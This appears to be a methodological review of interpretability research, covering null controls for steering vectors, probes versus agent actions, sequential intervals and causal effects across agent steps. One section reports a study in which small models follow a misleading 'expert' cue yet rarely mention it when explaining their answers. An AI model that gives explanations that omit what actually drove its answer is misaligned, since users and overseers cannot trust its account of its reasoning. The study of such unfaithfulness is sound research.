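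In each of 109 settings, he also compared the real vector with 20 null vectors of each kind. The real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the null effects in 105 settings for random vectors of equal length, in 92 for vectors of equal disturbance and in 79 for vectors made from scrambled labels. The effects of scrambled-label vectors average out, but a single one can point partly along the real direction by chance, which probably widens the spread of their effects. Studies should therefore report the spread of the null effects as well as their average.

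Twenty null vectors also limit how strong the conclusion can be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing explanations of a trained network against explanations of randomised ones. If $T$ is the real result and $B$ the number of null results, the usual estimate of the probability of a result at least this large under the null is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of null results} \geq T}{B + 1}.$$

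With $B = 20$, $\hat{p}$ is at least 1/21 (about 0.048), which leaves no room to correct for testing several layers or behaviours. Raj therefore treats his percentiles as descriptive.

A vector that passes these controls may still work differently in other settings. When Raj's models wrote free text, steering them towards hallucination and steering them away from it both raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4.

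### A cue that models follow but seldom mention

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, applied matched nulls to a case with a known cause. Small models answered multiple-choice questions that began with a cue, a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. The models chose that option more often than on the same questions without the cue, by 68.3 percentage points (Qwen3-1.7B), 63.8 points (Llama-3.2-3B) and 65.0 points (Qwen3-8B). When asked why they had chosen it, they attributed the answer to the expert in only 1.75%, 0.43% and 6.43% of explanations, respectively.

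When the explanation omits the cue, the computation that produces the explanation may not use the cue, or it may use the cue without the cue appearing in the text. Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence of use in three ways, and kept the answer fixed in every test so that interventions could affect only the explanation.

Attribution evidence identifies a few components that account for most of an effect. In Qwen3-1.7B, the top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much of the cue's effect on the explanation as random components from the same layers did. On a separate set of questions, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the minimum of 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance. Components can also score highly because they matter for writing any fluent text.

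For evidence of transport, he copied activations from the pass that produced the answer into the pass that produced the explanation. He measured the result on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue. A donor with the original cue moved the output by 0.194, and a donor whose cue named another option moved it by 0.189. The part common to both donors, $G$, and the part that depends on the cue, $C$, are

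$$G = \frac{0.194 + 0.189}{2} = 0.1915, \qquad C = \frac{0.189 - 0.194}{2} = -0.0025.$$

Almost the entire effect came from inserting foreign activations, which Eftekharizadeh traced to misaligned token positions. After he corrected the alignment, $C$ was −0.0009, with a 95% interval from −0.020 to 0.011.

The most specific evidence was recoverability. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that predict how the activations change when the cue names a different option, which explained 94 to 97% of the variation on new questions. He then either erased the part of the activation along such a direction or replaced it with its value under the other cue. An effect passed if it was distinguishable from zero and the null reproduced less than half of it, even at the upper end of the 95% interval. He later tested a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, under the same rules.

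| Model | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00% | −0.02% | Neither effect is distinguishable from zero |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.001% | 0.01% | Replacing has a detectable but negligible effect, and fails |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% | 0.00% | Scrambled-label directions reproduce 61 to 76% of the effect of erasing |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.06% | 0.05% | Replacing passes, but with unequal edit sizes |

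The percentages are shares of the effect of changing the cue itself, so even the largest is small. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the cue direction had more effect than erasing a geometry-matched one in all three repetitions, so researchers using only that control could have reported a success. The scrambled-label directions, whose edits were about as large as the real ones, showed that most of the measured effect can arise without the cue's identity. Erasing the real direction still had a larger effect than erasing the scrambled-label ones in all three repetitions, distinguishably so in two, so the cue's identity may contribute something.

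### Equal vectors, unequal edits

The pass in Llama-3.2-1B is hard to interpret because the edits along the real direction were larger than those along the control directions. Giving all directions a length of one does not prevent this. Suppose an activation is $(2, 6)$ under one cue and $(5, 6)$ under the other. Erasing the first activation's component along $(1, 0)$ moves it by 2, while erasing its component along $(0, 1)$ moves it by 6. Replacing a component with its value under the other cue moves the activation by 3 along $(1, 0)$ and not at all along $(0, 1)$. Replacements therefore tend to be larger along a direction fitted to the difference between cues than along any control.

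In Llama-3.2-1B, edits along the geometry-matched directions were about a twelfth as large as those along the cue direction. Edits along the scrambled-label directions were 36 to 39% as large and reproduced 16 to 23% of the effect. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, equal edits would have reproduced very roughly 40 to 65%, which is probably too much to pass the test. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and the difference in edit size, and did not rescale anything afterwards. He also points out that changing the cue changes whether the expert agrees with the answer, so the test could not have isolated the identity of the option even with equal edits.

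### Why a failed control means "not established"

According to Eftekharizadeh, a claim that the explanation uses the cue requires a passed test, comparable edits, and a contrast that isolates the right variable. A failed test means only that one intervention, at one site and strength, did not give sufficient evidence on one measure. The model may still encode the cue non-linearly or use it at other positions.

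The intervention in this experiment edited only the last token before the answer. The cue remained in the prompt, so information from it could still reach the explanation's tokens directly. Changing the cue's words slightly changed the model's predictions for the start of the explanation, so the explanation depends on the cue by some route, though perhaps only on whether the expert agrees with the answer. To claim that a model does not use a variable at all, a researcher would have to block every plausible route and show that the remaining effect is too small to matter.

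### Choosing the site, the data and the strength

A researcher who tries 32 layers at nine strengths has 288 chances to find an effect, and the best result will look impressive even if no effect is real. Eftekharizadeh therefore chose each layer before seeing any intervention results, based on how well the cue could be predicted from that layer. But this rule favours layers where the cue is easiest to read, which may not be the layers where the model uses it. It selected layers 2 and 3, near the network's input.

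Raj chose layers by their steering effects on separate validation questions, then froze his choices. The average effect was 12.5 points on the validation questions and 12.4 on new ones, so the search hardly inflated it. However, he tested the null vectors, which were made from scrambled labels, at the layers and strengths chosen for the real vectors. A stricter comparison would search for the best layer and strength for each null vector separately.

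Separate test data can overturn a promising result. On the questions that Eftekharizadeh used to finalise his design, erasing the cue direction in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect of 0.18%, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test questions, the effect was −0.06% and the interval included zero. He analysed the test data only once, because trying methods until one succeeds is also a way of searching for a positive result.

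Reports should state edit sizes in a form that others can compare. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets the strength of an edit as a fraction of the activation's length, because activations tend to be longer in larger models. Raj similarly reports

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \text{edit} \rVert}{\text{average } \lVert h \rVert}.$$

This ratio does not show whether an edit is larger than the normal variation between prompts, so researchers should also report the edit's size relative to a natural difference, as Shih and colleagues did.

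An intervention can have an effect without changing the generated text. In one repetition with Llama-3.2-3B, the text stayed the same in 1,987 of 2,010 comparisons. The model always picked the most probable token, so a small shift in probabilities usually had no visible effect. Eftekharizadeh kept the strength of the intervention the same and relied on the probabilities instead of the text. A researcher who wants to test stronger edits can fix a range of strengths in advance, apply the null vectors at each one and report all the results, rather than raising the strength until something happens.

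### Valid intervals when researchers check early

Researchers often check results while a test is running and stop once the results seem clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a single check, made when the test reaches a sample size chosen in advance. Each additional check raises the chance of getting a misleading interval.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a remedy for any score $Y$ between 0 and 1, such as whether a patch restored a tool call. The researcher first defines the estimand as an average over a distribution of prompts $\mathcal{D}$ and a distribution of interventions $\Pi$:

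$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\ I \sim \Pi}\left[Y(X, I)\right].$$

The result can depend on the choice of $\Pi$. In one of Asiaee's tests, a compressed image classifier matched the original network 99.0% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

If $\hat{\theta}_n$ is the average over $n$ independent tests and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error, an interval for a fixed $n$ is

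$$\hat{\theta}_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

To allow a look after every test, Asiaee divides $\delta$ among all possible sample sizes:

$$\hat{\theta}_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

The values of $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, so the probability that any of the intervals excludes $\theta$ is at most $\delta$. Suppose a patch restores the tool call on 900 of 1,000 prompts and $\delta = 0.05$. The fixed interval is 90% ± 4.3 points, and the one that allows constant checking is 90% ± 9.5 points. The wider interval has a lower limit of 80.5%, so a researcher who had planned to stop once that limit passed 80% could stop here.

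A more complex method that accounts for how much the scores vary needs far fewer samples. For a 13-head version of the name circuit in GPT-2 small, it needed 102 samples to establish that the circuit recovers at least 90% of the model's behaviour, compared with 1,875 for the formula above.

Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem to fail. Suppose the original plan draws intervention A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and that A always succeeds while B succeeds 40% of the time. The true average is 94%. If the researcher switches to drawing each half of the time, the raw average falls to 70%. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each result by its planned probability divided by its actual one, here 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for B:

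$$0.5 \times 1.8 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.94.$$

The new sampling plan may depend on past results but not on the result of the current test, and it must keep drawing a fixed share of interventions from the original plan so that no weight becomes too large. In Asiaee's experiments, concentrating on likely failures often increased the number of tests needed to confirm a high score. Someone who tests $K$ components and reports the best must also correct for that choice, for example by using $\delta/K$ for each. Asiaee acknowledges that none of this shows that the score measures the right thing. The intervals also assume that the inputs are independent, but the steps of an agent's run are not independent.

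### Counting runs instead of steps

Each step of a run starts from a history that earlier steps produced. An agent that misreads a file at step 3 may repeat the mistake at every later step, so fifty observations may reflect one error. A standard formula estimates how many independent samples such data are worth. With $n$ steps in total, $m$ steps per run and a correlation $\rho$ between steps of the same run,

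$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}.$$

If an experiment has 20 runs of 50 steps each, and steps within a run have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 steps carry as much information as about 93 independent ones. If the steps within each run are perfectly correlated, they carry only as much as 20 independent steps, and Asiaee's interval for a fixed sample size widens from ±4.3 points to ±30.

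Measurements from the same run are not independent, so patching one recorded run at fifty different steps does not provide fifty independent samples. A common solution is to resample whole runs, as *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) does for agents. Runs are repeatedly drawn at random, with replacement, and the result is recalculated each time to see how much it varies. The same problem arises when a model generates many texts from one prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups all texts from a prompt and its paraphrases, and estimates that counting them separately would inflate the sample size of one measurement more than a hundredfold. In a study of interacting agents, *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) notes that questioning agents again from saved states also adds no independent runs.

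Runs of the same task also differ without any intervention. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that estimates of an agent's success rate from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. This happened even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from token choice. One edited run and one unedited run may therefore end differently for reasons unrelated to the edit. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several independent runs per task, with the number based on the size of the effect researchers hope to detect. In an intervention study, repeated unedited runs would also show how much variation to expect without the edit.

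### Stating the assumptions

Whether a measured effect supports the proposed mechanism depends on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence singles out one causal explanation. More data cannot replace these assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers for such assumptions. None had a dedicated section on them, six discussed them partially and four did not state them at all. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating the assumptions this requires, and three more did so in part.

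Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers, using two human coders, who again recorded no dedicated section. They counted 19 papers that substituted a score for an assumption when they resolved the coders' disagreements strictly, and 26 when they resolved them permissively. The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases.

These counts are not estimates of how common the problem is. Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. For the 30 papers, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They could not tell from an abstract whether the main text had a section on assumptions, so the result of zero out of 30 adds little to the audit of ten. The pilot study by Joshi and colleagues suggests a similar pattern, with similar uncertainty.

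Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, which strategy supports it. They want the main text to list the assumptions and the reasons for believing them. For each core assumption, authors should provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of a finding that would count against it. Authors should also discuss how their conclusions would change if key assumptions failed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate and suggest that reviewers check them for real content.

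Claims about mechanisms need more assumptions than reports of measured effects. Reporting that adding a vector raised the rate of tool calls on certain prompts requires few assumptions, because the experiment measured exactly that. To claim that the model normally uses this vector to decide whether to call a tool, one must also assume that the edit did not activate an unused pathway and that the first output token reflects the decision.

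## Information an agent encodes but does not act on

In 2026, several research groups reported that agents choose badly even when a probe can read the better choice from their activations. If the model has the right information but does not use it, developers could improve the agent without teaching it anything new. However, an accurate probe and a bad choice are not enough to establish this, because the probe may compute something that the model never computes, or the model may use the information only in part.

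### From a probe to a test of use

To test whether a model uses a decoded property, a researcher first compares the probe with simpler predictors that don't use the activations. The researcher then edits the activations to change the probe's output, and compares what the agent does after this edit with what it does after a matched null edit.

Comparing a probe with a predictor trained directly on the prompt shows how much of the probe's success depends on the model. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play games against opponents with hidden strategies. They trained one linear predictor on the model's activations and another on the information in the prompt. The prompt predictor did almost as well as the activation predictor at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which is mostly counting, but it stayed near chance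 at identifying the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium. In those cases, the activations contain a result that a linear predictor cannot get from the prompt alone.

The final measurement has to be the agent's action. Editing along a probe's direction changes that probe's output by construction. If another probe's output also changes at a later position, this shows that the edit has spread through the network, but the agent may still take the same action.

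### Worse choices despite a readable better one

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies three open models in two environments. In the first, the agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid towards a goal and sees only the four neighbouring cells, while the prompt keeps a list of all cells seen so far. In the second, a simulated online shop called WebShop, the agent searches, clicks on products and earns a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matches the request.

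For the grid, they defined the value of a move $a$ in state $s$ as

$$V(s,a) = -d(s_a, g),$$

where $s_a$ is the cell the move leads to, $g$ is the goal and $d$ is the length of the shortest path on the map so far, counting unseen cells as free. For WebShop, they let the model continue 40 times from each product click and averaged the rewards. They then trained linear probes to rank the options, using activations from before the model wrote its action, and compared the probe's ranking with the agent's choice.

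| Environment and model | Both right | Only the agent right | Only the probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 8.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 9.5% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

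In the grid, the probe was right in almost every state where the agent went wrong. For WebShop, Luo and colleagues sampled the model's next action 48 times in each state and kept only states in which it clicked on at least two different products. The agent was right 49 to 55% of the time in these states, about the rate expected from choosing at random between two products. The share of wrong choices across all WebShop decisions could be quite different.

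### Reading a property and changing it

Luo and colleagues first tried to correct the agent by pushing its activations along the probe's direction, which had little effect. A network with only two activations illustrates why this can happen. Let $v$ be 1 if going left is better and −1 if going right is better, and let $n$ be unrelated noise. Suppose the activations are

$$h = (v + n,\ n),$$

and the agent goes left if $h_1 + h_2$ is positive. The best probe subtracts the noise, $h_1 - h_2 = v$, and is always right. The agent acts on $v + 2n$ and is often wrong. If $v = 1$ and $n = -1$, the activations are $(0, -1)$. The probe reads 1, for left, but the sum is −1 and the agent goes right.

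Pushing the activations by $t$ along the probe's direction, $(1, -1)$, gives $(t,\ -1-t)$. The probe's reading rises to $1 + 2t$, but the sum stays at −1, so the agent goes right for any $t$. When $v$ itself changes, the activations move along $(1, 0)$. A push of 2 in that direction gives $(2, -1)$, the sum becomes 1, and the agent goes left. The agent therefore uses $v$, mixed with noise, which shows that a probe can be perfect, the action wrong and the edit ineffective even when the information is in use.

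The two directions differ because a probe has to cancel out whatever else varies in the activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain the relation with a formula that Haufe and colleagues derived for brain imaging. If $w$ is the probe's direction and $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the direction in which the activations change with the property is

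$$a = \Sigma_h w.$$

In the small network, if $v$ and $n$ are independent and each has a variance of 1,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between the two extremes in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. With $\Delta\mu$ as the difference in means between two classes of text, and $\Sigma_W$ as the covariance within the classes, each direction is

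$$w_{\lambda} \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that corrects for other variation, as a good probe does, and a very large one gives the plain difference in means. For a fair comparison, each direction's steering strength was set to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction had 21 to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference in means. For sentiment, however, the two directions worked about equally well.

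The difference in means is not always the better choice. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, the difference-in-means direction separated the cases best but steered poorly and caused refusals and repetition. An average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, steered much better. Researchers therefore have to measure how well a direction steers, because they can't infer it from how the direction was built or how well it classifies.

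### An edit learned from natural differences

Luo and colleagues' alternative, natural value transport, reverses the probe's task. A probe predicts value from activations, whereas natural value transport predicts how activations change when value changes. For each training pair $i$, let $\Delta v_i$ be the difference in value and $\Delta h_i$ the difference in activations. They fit a matrix $B$ that minimises

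$$\sum_i w_i \lVert \Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2,$$

where $w_i$ weights the pairs and $\lambda$ keeps $B$ small. To raise the value of one option relative to another by $\delta v$, they add $\alpha B\,\delta v$ to the activations.

In WebShop, a pair consists of two products on the same page, and value is a single number. The solution is then

$$B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\Delta v_i\,\Delta h_i}{\sum_i w_i\,\Delta v_i^2 + \lambda},$$

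a weighted sum of activation differences in which pairs with a larger difference in value count for more. The method is thus a close relative of the difference in means. In the grid, a pair consists of two prompts that differ only in whether one cell is free or blocked, and $\Delta v_i$ is the resulting change in the four distances that the probe reads.

The learned edit was compared with several others by measuring how much each raised the log-odds of the probe's preferred action per unit of $\alpha$. One comparison edit used the probe's direction at a calibrated strength. In WebShop, this was the part of the learned edit along the probe's direction, so it could never be larger than the learned edit and was likely to be weaker. A fairer comparison scaled the probe's direction to the learned edit's length. That edit worked at some layers, but not consistently across tasks. The learned edit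 produced a clearer response, mainly in later layers.

Neither random edits of equal length nor shuffled edits consistently reproduced this pattern. To make the shuffled edits in the grid, Luo and colleagues mismatched the values and activations before fitting $B$, which tests whether the pairing matters. In WebShop, they instead scrambled the entries of the finished edit, which is closer to using another random direction.

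These controls show that the learned direction matters, but not that it carries only value information. Marking a cell as blocked changes the best move and often the move the agent prefers, so the edit may also contain part of the decision. The edit's strength in later layers would be consistent with that explanation. A stricter test would fit $B$ only on pairs where the values change but the agent's preferred move does not.

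Luo and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test, in which the probe picked the better option at each decision and the learned edit pushed the model towards it. On the 454 WebShop tasks that involved a choice between several products, the 32B model's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452. Its unsteered average over all 1,502 tasks was 0.293, but there is no steered figure to compare it with. The 7B model improved from 0.473 to 0.501 and GPT-OSS-20B from 0.417 to 0.458, each on its own subset of tasks. On 100 grid maps, the number of successes rose from 14 to 30 for the 7B model, from 58 to 64 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59 to 68 for the 32B model.

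This is good evidence that the probe's ranking is useful and that the controller can use it. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the original errors, because the probe learned from labelled outcomes that the agent did not have. The closed-loop test also had no random or shuffled edits for comparison. The unsteered 7B model went back and forth in 85% of its grid runs, and almost any disturbance might break some of those loops. In the grid, the controller also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the map with the probe's highest-ranked valid move, so some of the gain may have come from the probe selecting moves directly.

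### Dependencies between tool calls

A customer-service agent may look up a user's ID with one tool call and use it in the next. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained a probe to detect such dependencies in Qwen3-32B. They counted a later tool call as dependent on an earlier one if its arguments repeated at least four consecutive characters of the earlier call's output. Their data included 1,129 pairs of tool calls from 105 runs of simulated retail tasks.

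The probe reached an AUROC of 0.869 (the same measure as AUC, with 0.5 for guessing). Most of this was possible without the activations:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.869 |
| Overlap between texts, tool names and order | 0.830 |
| Tool names and order | 0.823 |
| Order of the tool calls alone | 0.792 |
| Untrained network's activations, plus order | 0.738 |
| Best of 500 probes trained on shuffled labels | 0.565 |

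The gain over order alone was 0.0775, with a 95% interval from 0.032 to 0.127. The activations therefore contain some information beyond order, but much less than one would infer from a comparison with shuffled labels.

Sun and Kazakov then found 80 pairs of runs that used the same tools in the same order but differed in one dependency. They copied the activation at the earlier tool call from one run (the donor) into the other. At layer 57 of 64, this moved the probe's output 0.016 toward the donor run. Part of that shift is automatic because the patched activation is one of the probe's inputs, so they also let the patch spread through the network and applied the probe at a later position they had not edited. The shift there was 0.0082, with an interval from 0.0055 to 0.0113. The same patch at layer 41 moved the output 0.0113 away from the donor run.

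The agent's next tool call never changed to match the donor run, and the donor's tool call did not become more likely. A replication with Llama-3.3-70B had the same behavioural result. Its shifts in the later readout were larger, at 0.084 and 0.069 in two late layers. However, a patch at the embedding layer, which was meant to have no effect, produced an average shift of 0.080, with an interval that included zero.

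Sun and Kazakov conclude that the information spreads through the network but do not claim that it controls behaviour. Their design gave behaviour little opportunity to change. Both runs in a pair used the same tools up to the dependency that differed, so the donor may not have favoured another tool. The probe also reads the later tool call only after the model has finished writing it. A record of where the call's arguments came from could help later reasoning without having helped to choose those arguments.

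### Maps and plans in a maze

Arghal and colleagues combined probes with patching to study goal-directedness in GPT-OSS-20B. A small non-linear network identified the contents of about 70 to 75% of maze cells from the model's activations, compared with 39% for a linear probe. After the model had reasoned in text, decoding accuracy fell from 75% to 60% for the map and rose from 41.5% to 66.5% for the next move.

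Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% were, and 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. They take this as a sign that many errors come from an inaccurate internal map. But at every maze size, the moves fitted the real maze better than the decoded one. The model probably had access to more precise information than the probe recovered, so an error in the decoded map may come from the probe.

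Arghal and colleagues rely on decoding for their claims that the agent holds a map and a plan, that reasoning shifts its focus to the next move, and that a faulty map explains many errors. Their patching experiments do not support these claims. At one of three layers, they copied in activations from prompts in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, and none of the 456 patches changed the move. Patching all layers together always changed it when they patched the maze's tokens or the token just before the answer. That confirms that the model reads the maze, but replacing every layer at the maze's tokens is almost the same as showing it another maze.

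In a follow-up, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, an overlapping team (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had similar difficulty when they edited the activations of the last 12 tokens of the same model's reasoning. Steering towards a chosen move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction of the same length. Replacing the activations of all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of pairs at the best layer, and editing the written reasoning was far more effective. The team chose these tokens because a probe could decode from their activations how decided the model was. The steering targeted the choice of move instead, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the model uses the property that the probe decoded.

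### What a gap between probe and action can mean

The model may compute the better action without using it to choose. Testing this directly would require removing the information and checking whether the agent's choices stay the same, which none of these agent studies does. In Luo and colleagues' grid, the agents picked the best move in 41 to 64% of states. They may well have partly used the value, as does the small network that mixes it with noise.

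It is also possible that the probe, not the agent, evaluates the moves. The grid prompt lists the agent's position, the goal and all known obstacles, and Luo and colleagues could decode the entire map without error in 72 to 80% of states. A linear probe with thousands of inputs may be able to rank the four moves from these facts. Their baseline for the grid, the distance to the goal ignoring obstacles, rules out only a crude shortcut. A linear predictor trained on the map in the prompt, like the one Sobotka and colleagues used, would be a much better baseline.

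In their main result, Sobotka and colleagues calculated that models would have earned more in about 95% of games by playing the best response to the opponent's strategy as decoded from the models' activations. But the opponent's strategy is the only property that their linear predictor could estimate almost as well from the prompt as from the activations. The models clearly played worse than the available information allowed, but it is less certain whether they had already extracted that information.

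When an edit fails, often the most likely reason is that it missed the pathway that affects the agent's choices. In the maze, changing one layer had no effect, while changing all of them always worked. In the grid and in WebShop, the learned edit shifted choices more consistently than an edit along the probe's direction. These results suggest that a failed edit along a probe's direction does not show that the information is irrelevant.

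Finally, the agent may be pursuing something other than value as the researcher defines it. Luo and colleagues count unseen grid cells as free, although the agent's prompt includes the statement "UNKNOWN does not mean free". Their definition therefore counts an agent as wrong if it prefers a longer path through known cells. In WebShop, the value of a click depends on what the same model does afterwards, so clicking on a well-matched product gets a low value if the model tends to leave without buying it.

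Okcu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by inferring the agent's values from its own choices. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, with four moves to choose from, so they are a poor guide to the agent's actual values. A simpler check would be to count errors only in states where several reasonable definitions of value agree. Some errors would remain, because 81.2% of the 7B model's runs in the main grid evaluation contained a back-and-forth loop, which makes no progress on any sensible definition. It is still unknown whether the model ever ranked the moves correctly in those cases.

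## Defining causal effects across the steps of an agent's run

Most patching and steering experiments measure a single decision, such as whether the next response begins with a tool call. Claims about agents usually concern later events, such as whether the agent deletes the wrong file, notices the mistake and still finishes the task. An edit to one model call can change all of these events through the action that call produces. The size of the edit's effect therefore depends on which later events the researcher allows to change.

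### Three routes from one call to the next

As a causal graph, the agent loop repeats one pattern at every step: the prompt determines the activations, these produce text and an action, the action changes the environment, and the text and the resulting observation enter the next prompt. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, write this loop as

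$$A_t = f_A(S_t, U_t^A), \qquad S_{t+1} = f_S(S_t, A_t, U_t^S).$$

$S_t$ contains the prompt and the model, including any edit to its activations, and $A_t$ is the action. The two $U$ terms represent randomness in token sampling and in the environment. An edit during one call can influence the next call by three routes.

| Route | Example | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Cached activations | The server reuses numbers that it computed during the edited call | Recompute the whole prompt without the edit |
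| Retained text | A plan that the agent wrote under the edit stays in the prompt | Substitute the text from the unedited run |
| Environment | The agent has deleted a file, so its next command fails | Restore the environment of the unedited run |

The cache holds keys and values, the vectors through which attention heads at later tokens read from earlier ones. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tested how much behaviour the cache can carry. They fine-tuned small models to adopt new behaviours, such as always answering in German. The fine-tuned model then processed the prompt, and the original model wrote the answer from the stored keys and values. Habits such as answering in German generally transferred, but skills such as extracting records mostly did not. These transfers happened within one response and came from fine-tuning, so they do not show how long a one-off edit would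 last in an agent. They are still a reason for researchers to report whether the server reused its cache after an edit.

Retained text can matter just as much. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, first meant to study agents that repeated a question the user had already answered, which happened in 45 to 67% of cases across three models. The repetition stopped when the scaffold showed the agent its own earlier question. Researchers can also change only the text, as *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) does with statements about whether a file is locked.

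Some set-ups are designed to remove one of the ways an edit to one call can affect later calls. In the maze that Okcu and colleagues used, each prompt shows the current grid and whether the agent has the key, but no earlier moves. Without cache reuse, an edit to one call can therefore affect later calls only by changing the state of the maze.

In a sandbox, a researcher could take each of the cache, the text and the environment from either the edited or the unedited run, which gives eight combinations. In some of these, the components are inconsistent with each other. For example, if the text includes a record of the agent deleting a file that still exists in the restored environment, the agent may react to the inconsistency rather than to the original edit.

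### Four effects of the same edit

Researchers can ask at least four questions about an edit, each with its own estimand.

| Estimand | Procedure | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the next action | Edit one call with the recorded history in the prompt, and compare the action | Does the edit change this decision? |
| Effect on a later action with the history fixed | Edit one call, force the recorded text, actions and observations up to a later step, and compare the action there | Does the edit affect a later decision other than through what the agent wrote and did? |
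| Total effect in a free run | Edit one call and let the agent and the environment continue | What happens in the end because of this one edit? |
| Effect of a repeated edit | Edit every call in a free run | What would happen if the change were permanent? |

In a fixed-history test, a one-off edit has no effect on a later action if the model recomputes every prompt from scratch, because the later call receives the same prompt and computes the same activations with or without the edit. The result would be zero even for an edit that ruined every free run, so it doesn't measure the edit's importance. The test is informative when the server reuses its cache or when the edit is still active at the later step.

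An edit can also have a large effect on the next action but a small effect on the final result. In Zavattari and colleagues' main experiments, agents asked which draft to send when only one fitted the request. Changing a single coordinate at the last token of the prompt turned 72 to 100% of these questions into correct actions, depending on the model. Edits along random directions changed at most one question in 74. But the unedited agents usually took the right action one turn later, after the user had answered. The edit therefore mainly saved the user's time, and a researcher who measured only whether the agent finished the task would miss this effect.

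Political scientists who study conversations with chatbots face similar choices. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) separates the effects of an opening message, a single later message, the chatbot's policy throughout, and the conversation that actually takes place. Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and an internet troll who each talk to a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms the exchange and the troll escalates it, so the same assignment leads to very different conversations. Comparing the rudest conversations with the mildest would partly compare trolls with therapists. Similarly, if a researcher steers an agent at every step and then compares the runs in which it behaved worst with the others, the difference may come from the tasks.

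### A risky first action

Suppose a coding agent has to update a database. It can change the data immediately, which is risky, or make a backup first. A researcher edits only the first call, which raises the probability of the risky action from 0.2 to 0.6. The task later fails with probability 0.8 after the risky action and 0.3 after the safe one. In free runs, the probabilities of failure are

$$\text{unedited: } 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.40,$$

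$$\text{edited: } 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.60.$$

The total effect is 0.20. In a fixed-history test, the researcher forces the recorded first action both with and without the edit and compares what happens next. The probability of failure is then the same in both cases (0.8 or 0.3, depending on the recorded action), so the effect is 0. Both results are correct, because the edit raises the probability of failure only through the first action, which this test holds fixed.

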